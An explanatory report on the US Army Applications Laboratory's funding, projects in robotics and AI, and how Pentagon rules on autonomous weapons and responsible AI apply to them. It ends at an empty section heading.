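# The Army Applications Laboratory and the US Army's adoption of AI and autonomous weapons

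## What is the Army Applications Laboratory, and how does it work with companies?

The Army Applications Laboratory (AAL) is a small US Army office in Austin, Texas, that pays commercial companies to adapt their technology to Army problems. Many are startups, and some had never held a military contract before. AAL builds nothing itself, as it told companies in an information sheet for one project: "we don't make things — we make things possible." Its projects range from fitness software to the robotic resupply of artillery. The four fields it listed for 2023 were robotics and battlefield AI, power and energy, human performance, and contested logistics, the Army's term for keeping troops supplied while an enemy tries to stop it.

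### Why the Army set it up

AAL grew out of Army Futures Command, a headquarters the Army opened in Austin in 2018. The new command was meant to bring together the Army's whole modernization effort and draw in companies from outside the usual defense industry, according to Defense Daily's *Army Activates New Futures Command In Downtown Austin*. The Pentagon calls such companies "nontraditional". AAL applies the term to companies that have had fewer than 20 Defense Department contracts in their history.

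AAL opened the following year. Futures Command explained why in AAL's *Army Applications Lab Broad Agency Announcement for Disruptive Applications*, a standing call for proposals. It said that much of what the Army wanted, from sensors and unmanned vehicles to health monitoring, already had civilian makers and markets. Casey Perley, who directed AAL for several years, made the case more bluntly when AAL published its first performance report (Army Applications Laboratory, 2024). Perley wrote that the federal government paid for two-thirds of research and development sixty years ago and now pays for about a fifth, and that the Army needs two years to get a new technology into its budget, by which time the technology is out of date.

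The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an older Pentagon office founded in 2015, had already run into that delay. It began by finding the best commercial technology and offering it around the Pentagon. In Defense One's 2024 interview *Meet the Army's tech incubator*, Perley said DIU showed that venture-backed companies would work with the military, but also that a product nobody had asked for could hardly enter the budget in under two years. AAL therefore starts with a problem that somebody in the Army already has, and looks for a buyer before it advertises for companies.

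AAL is easy to confuse with other defense organizations. DIU works for all the armed services, while AAL works on needs specific to the Army and, by Perley's account, tends to pick companies at an earlier stage, often with seed funding at most. The Army's xTech program runs prize competitions and has awarded more than $30 million since 2018, according to the U.S. Army's *Army FUZE xTech Launches Inversion Competition*. The Army Research Laboratory is the service's only laboratory for fundamental research, according to the U.S. Army's *New director takes helm at Army Research Laboratory* (2026). The Army AI Integration Center is part of DEVCOM, the Army's in-house science and engineering command, and it develops AI tools and trains soldiers and civilian staff in data science.

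### Who it answers to

The Army Applications Laboratory's place in the Army has changed once since 2025 and may be changing again. In July 2025, Army Applications Laboratory's *Privacy Policy* (2025) still described AAL as an initiative of Futures Command. In October the Army merged Futures Command with its training command to form the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), and AAL moved into the new command. According to its leadership page, Army Applications Laboratory's *Who We Serve*, the director of operations is responsible for keeping AAL in line with T2COM's policies.

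T2COM also took in the Futures and Concepts Command, which works out how future units should organize, what they will need and how they will fight, as Army Times' *Army marks elevation of futures and concepts to full command* (2026) explained. On October 1, 2026, acting Army secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The Army then turned the Futures and Concepts Command into FASCOM and gave it a bigger job. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*, named DEVCOM, the medical research command and the Joint Modernization Command among the organizations that come with it.

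AAL was not among them, but the list was partial, and an Army spokesperson told Scanlon that details of FASCOM's structure would come later. AAL probably answers to T2COM. It could well end up under FASCOM, given the new command's purpose, but the Army did not say so in October.

AAL's leadership is also new. Colonel Russ Cummings, a field artillery officer with three deployments to Iraq, is now executive director, and Zach Harrell, a materials physicist who rose through AAL's technical team, is the deputy. The handover from Perley must be recent, because Capital Factory's *Backstage Meet & Greet*, a listing for a late August 2026 event, still named Perley as executive director. AAL's office is on the eighth floor of Capital Factory, a co-working space in downtown Austin.

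### How the Army buys things

When the Army wants to buy a weapon or a system in quantity and keep it for years, it normally sets up a program of record, which gives the system its own line in the long-term budget and an office responsible for buying it. Before that can happen, the Army needs a requirements document, which formally states what the system must do. *Come Together* (2025), the Army Applications Laboratory's second performance report, explains that such a document also covers packaging, training and the people needed to run the system, and that the Army uses more than ten kinds of requirements document.

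A startup can finish a prototype long before any of this paperwork exists. Its development money runs out before the purchasing money starts, and it has nobody to sell to. People in the field call this gap the valley of death, and AFCEA's *Army Lab Seeks To Save Systems From Technology Boneyard* compares it to purgatory. AAL has acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Small victories* (2024), that some projects end there even after they meet every milestone and solve the problem.

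AAL cannot close the gap by itself, because it cannot buy equipment for the Army at large or issue it to units. According to an older AAL page, it also has no special legal authorities. It can help indirectly by bringing the eventual buyer in early and by influencing the requirements document, since a company on an AAL contract may help to shape that document or add performance targets to it. AAL reports that it had influenced 22 requirements documents by the end of 2024. That figure is hard to interpret because a year earlier AAL gave the same number for the desired characteristics added to such documents.

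AAL gets most of its money from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that funds small companies in phases. Phase I pays for a concept and Phase II for a prototype. Phase III covers follow-on work, which has to be funded from another budget, so the valley of death usually comes after Phase II. A company that already has a product can skip Phase I and apply directly for Phase II.

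### One problem from start to finish

In 2021 the commanding general of the 82nd Airborne Division asked AAL for a way to track soldiers' health and fitness. The Army's existing database held only physical fitness data, which did not follow soldiers when they moved to another post. The general wanted a record that would move with the soldier and also cover sleep, nutrition, mental health and spiritual health, so that leaders could spot a soldier in difficulty before an injury or a failed test. The case does not involve weapons, but AAL documented it unusually well, and a robotics project would follow the same process.

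AAL starts by taking a problem from an Army unit and rewriting it in language that a commercial company will understand, with examples of what a good solution might include. It does this under SPARTN (Special Program Awards for Required Technology Needs), its own way of running SBIR. In this case it had an obvious comparison, because professional sports teams already used software to decide which athletes were fit to play. AAL then posts the solicitation on its website and on the Pentagon's SBIR portal, promotes it by email and social media, and holds webinars and calls in which companies can question the Army's experts before they apply.

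Sixty-nine companies applied. AAL chose three for the fitness project, Kitman Labs, BridgeAthletic and CoachMePlus. Because the software already existed, all three went straight to Phase II with $500,000 each. AAL also runs security reviews on companies new to it. In its 2025 report, it said that 10.6% had raised a flag and that it had resolved or managed every case.

Soldiers from four units, including a military intelligence brigade and a medical battalion, then took part in a six-month pilot in which each unit tested all three systems. AAL collected more than 150 survey responses and shared the results with the companies so they could make changes. Based on that feedback, CoachMePlus received another $994,000, partly to better protect soldiers' health data, and later a further $250,000. This brought AAL's spending on the three companies to about $2.7 million.

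The last step is for an office to buy the product. Before the call goes out, AAL tries to find one that wants the product, has money in its budget and has a requirements document that allows the purchase. AAL's 2025 report lists a $6.5 million follow-on contract for the fitness software from CoachMePlus, by then called Virtuvia. Many projects get no follow-on contract. The likely buyer for robots and drones is about to change, because Telle's October memo also calls for a single office with authority to buy the Army's priority autonomous systems.

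SPARTN's main selling point is speed. Companies wait an average of 63 days for a Phase I contract and 89 days for Phase II, according to AAL's 2024 report. AAL attributes this to involving contracting officers early, so that they know the project before the paperwork arrives and find fewer errors in it. These averages are hard to judge without knowing when the count starts or how long ordinary Army SBIR awards take. On its older page, AAL claims 40 days to a Phase I contract, which may reflect a different period or way of counting. The payment schedule probably matters just as much to a firm of eight people. AAL pays when a company delivers agreed pieces of work rather than on fixed dates, so it can make the larger payments early.

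### Cohorts and VERTEX

The fitness project suited a contest between similar products. Other problems are too big for any one small company, so AAL pays a group of companies, called a cohort, to study the same problem. Perley told Defense One that a cohort might have five to 15 members, each offering one component. In the cohort on clearing a path through a minefield, some companies worked on detecting mines, others on destroying them, and one on software that would let a single soldier direct several machines. AAL hopes to combine the best components from three to six companies, with one company volunteering to assemble the full system.

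The Army does not specify the solution in advance, and cohort members spend time with soldiers and with the officials who would later decide on a purchase. Aron Kain, chief technology officer of BH Sensors and a member of one cohort, said that decision makers had become involved much later in the company's other SBIR work. His testimonial comes from AAL's own report and should be read with caution, but it illustrates how cohorts differ in practice. Cohorts can be short, and six companies spent 12 weeks on one for artillery resupply.

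AAL's work with companies depends on someone first describing the problem properly, which was already a step in the process when the Army Applications Laboratory (2021) briefed an industry consortium. Since April 2022, AAL has run a series of events called VERTEX for this purpose. Government staff first meet alone to check and adjust the situations they plan to present. More than 150 people then attend the event, including engineers, soldiers and Army officials. Companies have to apply, and AAL selects by job title as well as by company because it wants founders and engineers rather than sales staff. Mornings are for talks and panels, and in the afternoons small groups work through particular cases. At the February 2024 event on contested logistics, these included difficult landings on islands and the movement of "ugly freight".

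Companies don't win contracts at VERTEX, but AAL uses what it learns there to write later calls for proposals and to inform requirements documents. The founder of a small company spends several days on the event with no promise of revenue, but gets access to people the company would otherwise struggle to meet.

### Money and scale

The Army Applications Laboratory (AAL) obligated, or legally committed, $35.2 million in 2024. Congress had given the Army $17.1 billion for research and development in fiscal year 2024, so AAL's share was about 0.2%. The comparison is approximate because AAL's figure covers a calendar year and mixes money from two fiscal years, but the share would be tiny after any adjustment. AAL has since issued a third report, *Focus on Metrics*, covering 2025, so these are no longer its latest figures.

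About $25.0 million of the 2024 total was SBIR money. The other $10.2 million came from an unusually flexible line in the Army's regular research budget. AAL tells Congress in advance only that it expects to work in broad areas such as robotics, sensors or AI, and it need not name the project until the year it spends the money. Other government offices and private industry often add funds. From 2019 to the end of 2024, AAL awarded $123.5 million to companies, and these partners added $82.3 million.

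By then AAL had put 172 companies under contract, 141 of which had 100 or fewer employees. Fewer of the companies were new to the military than AAL's publicity might suggest. Only 29 had never held a Defense Department contract before, and 65 had held more than 20, so more than a third of the portfolio fell outside AAL's own definition of nontraditional.

AAL got about 70% of its money from SBIR, so it was vulnerable when the program's legal authority lapsed in October 2025. The interruption did not last, as the Army was again inviting small companies to submit Phase II proposals in 2026, for example through the U.S. Army's *xTech Kinetic Reach Competition*. It is unclear how many AAL awards the lapse delayed or ended. AAL still had its regular research money, and its standing call for proposals remains open until April 2029. As posted in 2024, the call allows for contracts, grants and cooperative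 agreements but has no dedicated funding.

The Army's own FUZE program may bring a more lasting change. Launched in September 2025 and modeled on venture capital, it combines Army SBIR, xTech and other schemes, with a projected $750 million a year according to the U.S. Army's *FUZE*. That is more than 20 times what AAL committed in 2024. FUZE has a similar purpose to AAL and includes AAL's largest source of money.

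## What have its projects contributed to Army autonomy and AI?

Until 2025, AAL worked mostly on supporting technology and services for weapons and robots, such as ammunition, maintenance and equipment connectors. The autonomy software for the Army's main robotic vehicle came through another office. Since then, AAL has been assessing finished autonomous products, including weapons, and offering them to units and other government buyers. It has published very little about how this newer work is going.

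### Resupplying the artillery

The Army was developing a long-range howitzer under its Extended Range Cannon Artillery (ERCA) program. The gun would use up its ammunition quickly, and soldiers were still restocking howitzers by hand. AAL and the Army team in charge of modernizing long-range artillery asked companies for solutions under the name Field Artillery Autonomous Resupply. Eighty-seven companies applied, and six received $150,000 each to work on the problem for 12 weeks as a cohort.

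A more conventional request might have asked for an automatic loader. The Army Applications Laboratory argued in its 2024 report that such a request would have excluded other useful ideas, such as better inventory software. The cohort's experience supports this argument, because the companies found that the Army had trouble tracking its shells as well as lifting them. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who then led the artillery team, was struck by "how amateur it looks to an outsider."

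Apptronik, a robotics company, proposed a robotic arm on the outside of the vehicle to lift artillery rounds and a table to receive them. Some rounds weigh 110 pounds, and only two of the roughly ten soldiers in a resupply team fit inside the vehicle to fill the racks. AAL paid $1.9 million for a prototype, which artillery soldiers tried in April 2021. A further $3.3 million paid for a version with arms inside and outside, mounted on a mock-up of the M992 ammunition carrier. In October 2022 soldiers operated it over several days and compared it with ordinary resupply. AAL reports that the system cut the time needed to reload the carrier and the howitzer by 60%, but does not give the number of trials. Testing on a mock-up is also easier than field use, where the system would have to work in mud and under fire.

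No one bought the arm. The office that manages self-propelled howitzers had wanted it developed further, but the Army's priorities changed and it moved the money elsewhere. AAL looked for another military use but did not find one. Its 2025 report does list a $375,000 follow-on contract for Apptronik, but does not give the contract's purpose.

In March 2024 Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, announced that the Army had also ended prototyping of the ERCA cannon and would not put it into production. AAL blames the arm's failure on the funding decision. This is plausible because the final trial used a mock-up of a carrier already in service, so work on the arm might have continued after ERCA ended if it had still been funded.

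The tools for tracking ammunition did better. CR Tactical received $1.7 million for the Cannon Ammunition Management System (CAMS), which combines records from several databases so that commanders can see what ammunition they have. Actuate built Vision-Based Inventory Management (VBIM), in which a camera scans the ammunition and computer-vision software fills in the accountability form. CAMS then uses those records to track the ammunition across the battlefield. Companies had proposed several ways to scan it, so AAL held a second competition for VBIM. Thirty-seven companies entered, and Actuate and a newcomer, Ubihere, won $1.6 million each.

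In December 2023 both tools moved to the Joint Program Executive Office for Armaments and Ammunition for further development, and CR Tactical was to combine them there as part of a larger ammunition information system. AAL lists a follow-on contract for CR Tactical worth $424,000, but does not report that any artillery unit was using the tools.

AAL also applied AI to ordering spare parts, where 25% to 40% of orders in the Army's logistics system contained errors. Two small companies, Modus Operandi and Geeks and Nerds, built interfaces that predict which part a soldier is looking for and warn about unusual orders. In a simulated exercise, the time to complete a form fell from 10–20 minutes to less than one, according to AAL's 2025 report. But AAL learned only toward the end of Phase II that more than a dozen other add-ons for the same system already existed, and officials had taken its project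 for another one. Modus Operandi later won contracts from the Navy and the Air Force for related work.

### Parts for the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) was to be an unmanned fighting vehicle that soldiers would operate remotely. AAL ran three projects related to it, on maintenance, tethered drones and a common connector for equipment.

The maintenance project sought software and sensors that could detect faults on the RCV, which would have no crew on board. On an ordinary combat vehicle, the most reliable fault detector is the crew, who hear a strange noise or smell something burning and tell a mechanic. AAL received 69 proposals, the same number it gives for the fitness software and for an anti-jamming antenna, which may be a coincidence. Ten companies developed concepts, and six went on to build prototypes with $11.2 million in Phase II funding.

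Each of the six supplied one part of the system:

- BH Sensors made the hardware that monitors the vehicle's components.
- krtkl built a circuit board that collects the readings, puts them into a usable format and sends them off the vehicle.
- Charles River Analytics wrote the software that uses the readings to predict failures.
- Qualtech Systems built a digital twin, a software model of the vehicle, which recommends what to do about a problem.
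- Hypergiant Galactic Systems displayed the results on the operator's screen.
- Exergi Predictive forecast fuel and power use, to help commanders plan missions.

No RCV was available for the final demonstration in July 2024, so the team moved the system to an autonomous artillery vehicle, which at least showed that it could work on another vehicle. Engineers ran the vehicle both normally and with deliberately introduced faults, and AAL says the system could predict failures and recommend maintenance. Introducing faults is a good test of whether the software can detect a problem, but it is weaker evidence that the software could predict the failure of a worn part weeks ahead. AAL gives no figures for missed faults or false alarms.

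The drone project drew 68 applications. AAL gave six companies $200,000 each and then chose two finalists, KEF Robotics and La Jolla Logic, which received $1.5 million each. The Army wanted a drone that could fly while tethered to a moving ground robot, steer around obstacles without tangling the cable, and detach and reattach itself. KEF used cameras and machine learning to build a long-range map as the drone flew, by day or night, and its planning software used the map to choose a path. La Jolla Logic adapted an obstacle-detection system from crewed helicopters that fly in poor visibility. Both systems had to handle bad sensor data and keep a record of places their sensors had already covered.

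AAL concluded that the companies had moved faster than the Army. The RCV, the only program that needed a tethered drone, was not far enough along to take one. AAL passed what it had learned to the Army's ground vehicle research center. The companies may well have been quick, but AAL had also paid for a drone that only one program could use, and AAL did not control that program's schedule.

The connector project was meant to make robots easier to equip and did not involve AI. Manufacturers use their own connectors, so a camera or jammer made for one robot rarely fits another. Draper and Axle Box Innovations shared $2.2 million to design a standard attachment, similar to the rail that lets soldiers fit different sights to a rifle. Both companies demonstrated working versions suitable for the RCV, and Draper made a smaller one for light drones. The Army was still evaluating them in March 2025.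 Among other lessons, AAL concluded that the Army first had to list the equipment each robot would carry, because designers otherwise cannot know how much power or data the connector must handle.

AAL did not supply the software that was to drive the vehicle. The Defense Innovation Unit and the Army gave that job to eight firms, according to Defense Daily's *Army, DIU Tap Eight Firms To Work On Autonomy Software*. They included Anduril and Palantir for the software architecture, and Forterra and Overland AI for navigation. Macey's *Full Ground Autonomy Integrated into Army SMET Vehicle for Uncrewed Breaching* reports that Overland AI's contract alone was worth $18.6 million. The three AAL projects together cost about $19.6 million.

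In May 2025, two months after AAL released its report, the Army canceled the RCV program as part of a wider reorganization, and all three projects lost their intended customer. AAL had listed three of the six maintenance companies as successes. Two had become subcontractors on RCV bids, and the third, Exergi Predictive, had a contract backed partly by the RCV office. The connectors and the drone software could be useful on other machines if someone in the Army wanted them.

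The Army kept buying ground autonomy, but as software for infantry vehicles it already owned. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army awarded about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to fit their software to these vehicles, and that soldiers were due to evaluate the results in May 2026. Forterra and Overland AI had both worked on the RCV, and their driving software was evidently easier to move to a new vehicle than a drone designed for a tether.

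### The turn to ready-made autonomy

On August 18, 2025, AAL's parent command invited companies to supply autonomous systems to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Companies had 18 days to submit responses of up to three pages. Army Applications Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems for 4ID Experiment*, the information sheet for the invitation, called for products that could operate in the "air-ground littoral", the space from the ground up to a few thousand feet where small drones fly. The products also had to work with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new software for connecting sensors, vehicles, soldiers and command posts. The division was already testing an NGC2 prototype.

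The call covered eight areas that together include most of what a division does: movement and maneuver, mission command, intelligence, reconnaissance and target acquisition, fires, sustainment, protection, and information. Army Contracting Command's *Call for Solutions* (2025) gives examples for each, from predictive maintenance and casualty evacuation to software that recommends courses of action to a commander. Under "fires", the examples include drone swarms, robotic vehicles that provide direct fire, and loitering systems that "engage autonomously with predefined rules of engagement."

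Soldiers were to use the chosen products for about a year from early 2026, possibly including a rotation at one of the Army's combat training centers. They would judge whether each product was easy to use, met mission goals and worked with NGC2. This trial would be far longer than the one for Apptronik's arm, which lasted a few days. One drawback for small companies was that, according to the notice, proposals costing the Army little or nothing might get preference. A company with wealthy investors can more easily afford to lend a division its drones for a year than one that relies on its next contract for income.

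More than a year later, neither AAL nor the Army appears to have named the companies chosen, described what the division's soldiers tried or announced a purchase, so outsiders cannot tell whether the call worked. The year of trials may still be under way, and the Army said it would treat its list of approved products as sensitive procurement information.

AAL's best-documented recent contract is for a project involving a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. In December 2025, Allen Control Systems (2025) announced $1.5 million from AAL, with options for up to $4.5 million more, to prepare its Bullfrog weapon station for use on five types of combat vehicle. Bullfrog is a robotic mount that uses AI to aim a gun, and the company sells it mainly as a defense against small drones. The contract covers fitting the weapon to vehicles and is not an Army-wide order.

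AAL opened a broader scheme, DevX Autonomy, on December 30, 2025. The official notice, reprinted in SamSearch's *DevX Autonomy* (2025), names AAL and T2COM as sponsors and invites hardware and software for autonomous and unmanned systems. A company submits a six-minute video instead of a written proposal. Government experts assess the video against published criteria, and if they approve it, the product goes into an online catalog that any government buyer can search. A company that fails gets feedback and can try again.

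AAL calls the approved products "award-ready", meaning that the competitive part of the purchase is done and an office that likes a product can move straight to a contract. Soldiers have not necessarily tested the product, and AAL's official page for the scheme, *From Development to Experimentation*, describes no physical trial before approval. One of the seven categories is "lethal capabilities"; the others are platforms, payloads, mission-enabling solutions, sustainment, subcomponents and disruptive innovations. A video may be enough to judge a motor or a battery, but a buyer would need much more evidence to judge a weapon that controls when it fires.

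Trideum (2026), a contractor founded in 2005, announced in August that two of its products had passed. One disguises radio signals so that software misidentifies them. The other uses specially designed patterns, called adversarial patches, to attack or protect the computer vision of autonomous systems. Trideum did not report selling either product, and AAL does not seem to have published a list of DevX purchases.

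DevX seems inconsistent with AAL's practice of starting from a problem someone in the Army already has. Building a catalog of approved products and then finding customers for them is closer to the Defense Innovation Unit's early approach, which AAL set out to improve on. But demand for drones and autonomy is much stronger now than it was then, and that may be enough to make the catalog work.

### Whose agenda is it?

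AAL says it has influenced 22 requirements documents, which suggests it has some say in what the Army buys. It does not name the documents or describe what it changed in them, so readers cannot tell whether the changes were major or minor. In one fairly concrete case, AAL spent $4.7 million on lighter motor-generators for drones, and says the work led to new requirements in the existing drone program. The Army was also considering AAL's remotely laid obstacles for a requirements document in early 2025.

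AAL's position in the Army used to help. It reported directly to Futures Command, and Perley, then AAL's director, told AFCEA that the commander, General James Rainey, was one of about three people in the Army who could sign requirements documents. AAL therefore had direct access to someone who could approve a requirement, though the decision was Rainey's. It is unclear whether AAL has equally direct access under T2COM.

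Program offices and modernization teams could request subjects for VERTEX events, and others were based on guidance from the command's senior leaders. In 2024, one VERTEX covered the air-ground littoral, and another, held in partnership with NGC2, covered battlefield data and networks. The call for the 4th Infantry Division a year later combined the two subjects. AAL seems to have done preparatory work for that call, on subjects the Army already considered urgent.

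AAL has had more influence on how the Army understands a problem after the Army has chosen it. The artillery team wanted faster resupply and learned that its record-keeping was part of the problem. In the maintenance project, AAL noticed that the RCV's design included no requirement for predictive maintenance, and introduced its companies to the manufacturers competing to build the vehicle. It has also pressed the Army to let soldiers operate autonomous machines themselves, because at trials they typically watch a company do it. By early 2025, AAL was working with the Army's test command on the safety approvals this would require. These contributions are useful but fall well short of setting the Army's autonomy agenda, a role AAL does not claim. In War on the Rocks, it said it measures its impact mainly by the technology it hands over and by the inexperienced companies it finds and supports.

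AAL is unlikely to take on a larger role because its awards are small compared with the Army's major technology contracts. In October 2026 Anduril won a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to field the data layer of NGC2 (McMiler, 2026, *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*). The initial period alone is worth $162.8 million, more than AAL awarded to all its companies from 2019 to 2024. Nine other firms will share $93.6 million to build applications for the same system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). AeroVironment's contract for counter-drone equipment could reach $500 million by June 2029 (Jamison, 2026, *AeroVironment Lands $500M Army Counter-Drone Contract*).

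The $1.8 billion and $500 million are ceilings, and the Army may spend much less. NGC2 is command software, so only part of it concerns autonomy. Even so, AAL's $35.2 million for 2024 had to cover all its work, including fitness software and gym designs. That budget is closer to the Army's smaller prototype awards, such as the $15.5 million for self-driving infantry vehicles.

AAL may matter more as an early customer for companies that later compete for bigger programs. In August 2026 the Army chose six firms to build robots that carry supplies to infantry and bring back the wounded (John 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). One of the six was Hendrick Motorsports (Breaking Defense, *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*), for which AAL had already listed a $24 million follow-on contract. Carnegie Robotics,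 which shares a name with CR Tactical, won a place in a separate project on unmanned supply vehicles (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*).

It is hard to know how much AAL contributed to either award. Hendrick is a famous racing organization and could probably have reached the Army without AAL's help. AAL also ran a cohort on minefields before the Army chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for its own autonomous breaching program in July 2026 (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). The Army may have drawn on what AAL's companies learned, but it has not said so.

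## How do the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and responsible AI apply to its projects?

Most of AAL's projects fall outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because they are not weapons. The Pentagon's AI principles still apply to those that use AI. A few newer efforts, including obstacles that attack vehicles far behind enemy lines, may need approval from top Pentagon officials before the Army can develop or field them. AAL has not reported such a review for any project.

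### What the weapons directive requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets standards for weapons with autonomous functions and adds an extra review for the most autonomous ones. It doesn't ban any weapons, as the national security site Lawfare points out, though many people believe it does.

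The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as a person decides what it attacks.

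Missiles are semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a formation of six enemy tanks on a screen and sends the missiles after them, because that formation is a specific group. A drone sent to patrol a valley and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It requires controls that operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and a clear way to turn its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get more input from an operator.

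However the armed services buy these weapons, they must test them under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for unexpected behavior, probe the weapon's cyber defenses and confirm that its autonomy software can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. Later changes to the software need more testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon also needs a legal review.

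An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials review the test plans or results and the legal review, and check whether the design leaves enough room for human judgment. If the Army later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets, the weapon needs a new review.

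Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

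The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, cyber tools or any system that is not a weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the new version, with its flowchart and a working group to advise programs, made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

### The five AI principles

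The Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI in February 2020, and Directive 3000.09 repeats them for weapons:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data and design.
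- **Reliable:** the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can shut it down if it misbehaves.

These principles are too general to put in a contract. A small company can prove that its camera miscounts fewer than one shell in a thousand, but it would struggle to prove that it took "deliberate steps". The directive therefore assigned the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and its research chief to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". A separate Responsible AI strategy was to guide their work.

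### What has changed by December 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so any conclusion based on the directive's 2023 text is provisional.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

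People also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors an update and notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the directive's definition to software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. That change would matter to AAL, whose 2025 call for the 4th Infantry Division included tools for recognizing targets in real time.

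The memorandum weakens the five principles without cancelling them. It requires the Pentagon to bring its related guidance into line with a different list, under which AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for its use. "Reliable" and "governable" fit that list. "Equitable" has no close counterpart, although the memorandum forbids building ideological bias into AI. It is unclear how much of the Pentagon's responsible AI staff and guidance remains.

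Early in 2026 the Pentagon also moved to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the June memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A startup used to releasing software updates overnight would have to get approval first for any that materially changed the system.

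Congress may impose firmer rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 already requires annual reports to Congress, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

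The final act could drop or weaken any of these provisions. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Vincent (2026) reports near-term deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon is setting up, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's role in weapons reviews, if any, is unclear.

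### Which AAL projects fall under the rules

The weapons directive does not cover AAL's software for maintenance, ammunition tracking and spare parts, or the robotic arm and the tethered drone, which carried no weapons. The AI principles still apply wherever these projects use AI. To meet the "reliable" principle, for example, the Army would need to know how often the maintenance software misses a fault. AAL has not published that figure, and it does not appear to have explained how it checks projects against the principles.

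The directive covers armed vehicles that soldiers operate remotely, so it applied to the Robotic Combat Vehicle. But if a soldier picks every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review.

The Bullfrog gun mount, which AAL is paying to fit to combat vehicles, could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous. If a soldier selects each drone and the mount only aims, it is semi-autonomous. If the mount selects drones and fires while a crew member supervises, it is autonomous, but the exemption for defending crewed vehicles probably applies. The Army would need senior approval or a waiver to use the autonomous mode against infantry.

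Officials are under growing pressure to approve such weapons quickly. In a November 2026 memo, Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo still provides for legal reviews, and the reported text does not set aside Directive 3000.09.

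The loitering systems in the 4th Infantry Division call, which would "engage autonomously with predefined rules of engagement," look like clear candidates for senior review. Rules written in advance can describe a type of target, but they cannot identify a particular enemy column that nobody has seen yet. A system that relied on them to choose its targets would be autonomous under the directive. It would need the review unless the Army used it only for an exempt purpose, such as defending a base against drones.

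The Army Contracting Command notice for that call covers export controls, data storage and intellectual property in detail, but does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the AI principles. The directive still applies to the Army, and the broader solicitation behind the call may address it. But a startup new to defense could read the whole notice without learning that its product might need approval from three senior officials.

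The division's year of trials would not require the fielding review, because the directive does not count tests, exercises or experiments as fielding. But the notice allows other Army units to choose approved products for "limited deployment". If a unit took an autonomous weapon on a real operation, that would be fielding. The same applies to weapons in the DevX catalog.

### Deep Terrain Shaping Obstacles

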